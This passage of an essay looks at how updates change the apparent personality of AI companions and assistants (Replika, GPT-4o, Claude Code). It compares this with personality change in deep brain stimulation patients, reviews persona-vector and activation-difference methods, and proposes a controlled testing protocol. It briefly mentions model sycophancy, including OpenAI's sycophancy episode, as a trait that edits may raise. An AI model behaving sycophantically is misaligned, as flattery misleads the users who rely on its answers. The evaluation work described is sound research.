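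In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role play from the app without warning, and companions that used to flirt began to change the subject. De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika forums before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day and positive ones from 24 to 60. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty connected the sadness with changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether.

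These users were right that their companions had changed. But people choose whether to post, so the number of complaints does not show how many users noticed a change, just as the number of published cases does not show how many DBS patients change.

Users may also suspect a change when there is none. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion on a 100-point scale. When the update made the companion cold, the average rating was 51, and it fell to 39 if the company offered to restore the old version. When the companion behaved as before, the same offer raised the average from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people wonder whether something had changed.

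People can also feel that a companion has lost its identity when it improves. In another of their experiments, people imagined that their companion had simply become better at understanding language. On average, they rated its loss of its original identity at 46, compared with 18 when nothing had changed. The result resembles the case of the wife who preferred her husband as he was before his successful operation, though users might react differently to a real update.

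The largest dispute of this kind concerned GPT-4o. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025 and announced in early 2026 that it would retire the model. Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and found its successor less competent and less collegial. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the protesters' posts by theme and found that many were about trust in the company, the notice it had given and the organisation of the protest, rather than the model's character.

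Keeman and Keeman tested the complaint that the newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, five times each, and had a judge model score all 2,100 answers. Average empathy was 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences between the three models were not significant. But GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) and more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. The researchers concluded that users had noticed a real change but mistook it for a loss of empathy.

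That is possible, but the study can't show that the users were wrong about empathy. Every model's instructions included "Be warm", which could easily hide a difference in how warm the models are when nobody asks for it. The scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for one model to stand out. GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, whereas many of the protesters were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 itself. The judge was a product of Michael Keeman's own company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts.

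In another case, people who used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, complained from early March 2026 that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's tests did not initially reproduce the problem, but it eventually traced the complaints to three causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction limited the length of its answers. A broader set of tests then showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3 percent.

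The underlying model had not changed. Users could tell that the assistant was behaving differently but not why, much as a wife cannot tell whether her husband's apathy comes from the stimulation or from a lower dose of medication. Sometimes users do not know which model is answering. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new releases, quotes someone who complained that ChatGPT ignored their choice of model. User reports are therefore better evidence that something has changed than of what has changed or why.

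### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a trait. They instruct the model to show the trait in some answers and to avoid it in others, then subtract one set of average activations from the other:

persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

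The result is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding it to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. After an edit, researchers can measure how far the activations have moved along this direction. The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the vectors predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

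Measuring activations doesn't require a model to describe itself, and it might reveal a change before anyone thinks of the right test question. But researchers typically use a judge model to select the answers from which they calculate the vector, so the judge's mistakes can affect the measurement. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that the method only works if the model already expresses the trait strongly enough, so it can miss weak traits.

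A vector may also capture more than one trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors are partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse requests. Similarly, when Hahm and colleagues added the vector for loving owls to the model that had read about owls and acacia trees, the model also began to name the acacia as its favourite tree. This still happened after they removed the part of the owl vector that overlapped with the acacia vector.

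Comparing activations before and after an edit can mislead if the edit changes which direction corresponds to a trait such as kindness, because a measurement along the old direction would no longer measure that trait. This problem resembles response shift in patients. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a model's map of trait directions stays the same after fine-tuning.

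Researchers can also compare the two copies without choosing a trait in advance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. For each model, it averaged the differences in activations from the original over the first few words of unrelated web texts. Amplifying this average difference and adding it back made the subject of the training clear in the model's output. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only talk to the models.

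This method shows what a model was trained on, but a model does not always behave as its training data would suggest. The method also works best on artificial cases, because mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Fine-tuning on varied data could therefore change a model's character and leave little for the method to find. A shift in activations is a reason to test the model's behaviour, but it cannot replace that test.

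### A protocol based on the clinical studies

The weaknesses of the DBS studies suggest how to test an edited model:

1. **Choose the traits and the threshold before the edit.** The list should include traits that the edit is not supposed to affect. Houeto and colleagues set their cut-off only after seeing the scores. A developer can avoid this by testing the unedited model twice and working out the threshold for reliable change from the two runs. Because a few traits on a long list may seem to change by luck, any change needs confirming on new questions.
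2. **Measure before and after under the same conditions.** The prompts, settings and version of the judge should be identical. It is also better to ask many different questions than to ask a few repeatedly, since 100 answers to ten questions say little about an eleventh.
3. **Include two controls.** One is the unedited model. The other is a copy that has had the same amount of fine-tuning on neutral examples, which plays the part of sham stimulation. If the neutrally trained copy also becomes more sycophantic, the content of the edit is not the cause.
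4. **Blind the raters.** Human raters and judge models should see answers from all the copies in random order, without labels. People should check a sample from each copy to estimate the judge's errors, and should guess which copy wrote each answer, to check that the style has not given the edit away.
5. **Repeat the edit.** Fine-tuning involves chance, so a single edited copy is like a single patient. A claim about a method of editing needs several copies made in the same way.
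6. **Let people explore.** Experienced users should talk to the edited model freely, and developers should turn their complaints into new tests. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed itself to blocking a release on such impressions even when the measurements look good.

Developers can also keep the old model and run it beside the new one, whereas clinicians have no copy of the patient from before the operation to compare him with. Switching off the stimulator does not reverse other changes since then, such as those in his medication, his stage of illness or his marriage.

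A company could also test the users' reports by giving long-term users the old and new models for two weeks each, unlabelled and in random order, and asking them to describe both and pick out the one they knew. If they reliably recognised the old model and called it warmer, a judge's finding of equal empathy would be hard to accept. If they could not tell the two apart, their distress would more likely have come from the company's announcement than from the model's character. Each model would need its original instructions, settings and memory of past conversations, because Claude Code seemed to its users to have changed when only the setup around the model had.
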